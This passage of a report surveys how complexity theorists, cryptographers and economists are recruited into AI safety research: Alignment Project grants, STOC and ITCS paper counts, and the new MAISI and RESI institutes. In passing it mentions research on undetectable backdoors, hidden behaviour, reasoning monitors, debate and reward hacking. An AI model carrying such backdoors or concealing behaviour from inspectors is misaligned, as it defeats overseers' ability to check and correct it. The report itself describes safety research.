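Three of the ten projects are in economics or game theory, and none is mainly in complexity theory, information theory or cryptography. These ten are a poor guide to the other 50 because funders and universities choose which awards to publicise. The Alignment Project did support work in complexity theory, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, on checking a single AI.

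The award to Bergemann and Morris suggests that outreach can work. In its call for proposals, UK AISI cited their 2005 paper on designing rules that don't depend on detailed knowledge of the players, and asked whether such methods could help with an AI whose full range of actions nobody knows. The two economists then won a grant, and by September 2026 they and a colleague had produced the most developed theory of incentives for AI so far. They might have turned to the subject anyway, but UK AISI made it easy for them to see where their existing work applied.

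### Papers at theory conferences

Complexity theorists publish mainly at conferences. The typical topics listed in the STOC 2027 call for papers include cryptography, economics and computation, and the foundations of machine learning, fairness and privacy. AI safety isn't on the list, though the organisers encourage papers that extend the reach of the theory of computing. They have also planned an AI Day after the main conference.

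Among the first 58 titles on STOC's public list of 1,665 submissions, one is about language models and none mentions AI safety. If the list were in random order, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that less than about 5% of all the titles mention AI safety, which could still be more than 80 papers. The order isn't random, because some authors submitted several papers in a row, so the limit could be higher.

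Accepted papers show a similar pattern. None of the first 120 titles on STOC's 2026 list mentions AI safety, though one concerns the computational hardness of transformers and another the range of functions that neural networks can express. Of the first 40 papers on the 2027 list for the conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS), the closest to scalable oversight, judging by its title, is *Aligning prover incentives by hiding the problem statement*, by Nathan Sheffield, Ryan Williams and Zoe Xi.

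A mathematical tool may be important for AI safety long before "safety" appears in a paper's title. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, on STOC's 2026 list, sounds remote from AI, but three of its four authors, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, also wrote that year's paper on statistically undetectable backdoors.

Trends in the number of papers will be even harder to interpret. ITCS received 66% more submissions for 2027 than for 2026, and STOC attributes such growth to AI tools that make papers easier to write. If the number of safety papers also rose by 66%, their share of submissions would be unchanged, and there might be no more theorists working on safety than before. A count of different authors over several years would be more useful. Economists need a different measure because they often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it.

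### A few productive groups

Complexity theory and cryptography have contributed the most. Researchers in these fields have designed several forms of debate, proved how far some of them can be improved, and shown which backdoors an inspector can't find. Economists had a large body of older theory, but they have proved fewer new theorems about AI. Information theory has contributed the least. The two 2026 papers on monitoring a model's reasoning use its measures, but cryptographers produced most of the results about hidden behaviour.

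A small number of people wrote much of this work. Irving, Brown-Cohen or both co-wrote the original debate paper and the papers on doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the simpler protocol that followed. Guan co-wrote three of the results on checking a single AI. Goldwasser co-wrote at least four papers on backdoors, defences against them and models that prove their answers.

This concentration is risky because few people can spot a mistake, such as the one in the early preprint on prover-estimator debate. But newcomers can contribute quickly, as the three researchers who corrected that mistake did by helping to design a better protocol.

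Theorists also have some influence over what the Alignment Project funds. UK AISI names seven expert advisers, including Goldwasser, who directs research on resilience at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. Both endorse the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln thinks they suit problems where the solution has to withstand optimisation pressure from a system that is in effect searching for ways round it. The other five work on machine learning, AI safety or the study of the mind, and none is an economist or an information theorist.

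UK AISI's conference in London, from 29 to 31 October 2025, was meant to bring more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification into safety research. Irving advertised it on a forum for users of Lean and offered help with travel costs. The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with links to the research agenda. If people who work with formal proofs don't see how complexity theory relates to AI safety, a funder may have to explain the problems before it can recruit people to solve them.

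### New institutes

Two institutes announced in 2026 aim to bring theorists together in person. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September. He is a co-founder and its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that Coefficient Giving has provided an initial $10 million. That is a sixteenth of its award to Resolution. MAISI plans to invite up to 30 mathematics professors at a time to spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area, learning from and working with people who develop advanced models.

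MAISI's first full research semester starts in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI will run seminars and working groups like a university department and teach newcomers the existing theories before they try to add to them. When speed matters, it will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts.

Tsimerman's account of the problem is closer to ARC's work on network weights than to work on debate or incentives. He asks how to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a network what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. MAISI could therefore attract many mathematicians without adding much to complexity theory, information theory or game theory. Tsimerman is still trying to interest a wider public. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) argues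 that mathematics is critical to a rigorous understanding of any technology's foundations.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is much closer to the three disciplines. Its founders are Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. RESI's possible first topics include checking delegated work, incentives, the law and cryptographic tools for AI safety. It has not yet chosen its working groups or their leaders. The Edward Charles Foundation hosts RESI, according to the donation page *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*.

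RESI's founders take the history of cryptography as their model. Designers used to invent a code, wait for someone to break it and then patch it. Researchers later defined what it meant for a code to be secure and built schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety. It also plans to study composition, meaning whether a guarantee about one component still holds when developers combine it with other models, tools and people. For example, a proof that a model reveals nothing private in a single answer might not cover an agent that gives a thousand answers and stores notes between them.

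The history is encouraging, but cryptographers had an easier task in one respect, because they could define secrecy by what an attacker can learn from a message, without describing the rest of the world. A definition of harm has to cover far more. RESI's topics may offer a sensible way around this, since delegated computations and incentives are easier to define than harm in general.

Neither institute has had time to produce much, so for now they are evidence of what funders and prominent theorists want to happen. MAISI's 30 places are for people who already hold academic posts, so a better measure of its success will be how many are still working on safety a year or two after they leave.

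### What attracts theorists and what keeps them away

Tsimerman told Be Giant that MAISI isn't interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". This attitude carries little career risk for a Fields medallist, but a doctoral student needs publications that a hiring committee will recognise. A blog post that helps other researchers may do little for its author's career. RESI also puts early sharing ahead of being first to publish. It promises to help junior researchers get credit and advance their careers, but doesn't explain how.

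Conferences could help by giving AI safety the same standing as privacy and fairness, which are already among STOC's topics. Like AI safety, both concern how computers affect people, and both began with vague concepts. With that standing, a student could work on AI safety without leaving the mainstream of the field. STOC's call for papers already allows such work in principle, but students also need to believe that reviewers will value it.

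Vague problems are another barrier, because alignment researchers often have to find the question before they can try to answer it. Tsimerman argues that mathematicians are comfortable with problems whose answers nobody knows, but in most of mathematics the question itself is precise. Some theorists enjoy looking for the question, and RESI's founders made their reputations partly through new definitions. Others would rather prove theorems, and they can start with UK AISI's list of well-defined problems. As AI takes over such problems, newcomers may have to move on to writing definitions sooner than they would like.

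Short grants make changing fields risky. The Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, while a doctorate usually takes at least four. A professor can add a one-year project to existing work, but can't responsibly ask a new student to base a thesis on funding that may end before the thesis is finished.

Theory is also becoming more expensive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at Resolution had AI agents translate resolution of singularities, a major theorem about geometric shapes that singular learning theory relies on, into Lean. The researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that broke the proof into small steps. Other agents then carried out the plan in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $135,000. This is probably more than a Canadian project's grant for a year, although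 those projects also receive computing resources. A theorist with little funding can still find good definitions, but may not be able to compete with a well-funded group at turning them into checked proofs.

AI companies also attract theorists. Barak works at OpenAI while keeping his Harvard post, and Tsimerman took leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. ITCS lists Jelani Nelson, an expert on algorithms for large streams of data, under both Berkeley and Anthropic. Kalai moved the other way. We can't tell from these cases how much salaries matter, because companies also offer access to the newest models and a chance to influence them. Theorists who join companies don't necessarily work on guarantees.

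The same is true of theorists who teach AI safety. Barak's autumn 2026 course at Harvard, *CS 2881 AI Safety*, has 13 lectures on subjects such as cyber capabilities, reward hacking, regulation and biosecurity. Neither complexity theory, information theory nor game theory appears in any lecture title, which fits Barak's preference for experiments over theorems. Some of the theorists best qualified to work on guarantees may decide, once they know AI safety well, that other work is more useful.

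### Use by developers

No AI company has publicly said that a theorem about debate, backdoors or incentives led it to change how it trains or releases its main models. Google DeepMind has used debate to train a model of useful size, but only in an experiment on competition mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, which shows they think theory might be useful but is not evidence that they have used it.

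Developers have adopted guarantees for properties that are easier to define, as in Google's VaultGemma and the verified privacy software at Amazon Web Services. In both cases, engineers could state the property exactly and apply the theorem to the system they were building. No developer can yet confirm that a real model meets the assumptions of the debate theorems.

Theory's influence could also be hard to see. A company might abandon a plan to rely on filters after reading Ball and colleagues' impossibility result, without anyone outside knowing. Theorists who join companies bring their habits of thought with them, and RESI expects ideas to spread partly through visitors from the leading companies. The lack of public examples therefore doesn't prove that theory has had no effect, though these possibilities aren't evidence that it has had one.

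RESI argues that developers will have a reason to adopt guarantees because safety concerns already delay the release of some models. A method that gave more assurance without making a model less useful could shorten those delays. That condition is hard to meet, and VaultGemma doesn't meet it. Adoption can also take a long time. Researchers defined differential privacy, the method behind VaultGemma, in 2006, and Google released the model 19 years later. Theorists who expect superintelligence within a few years need developers to use their results much sooner.
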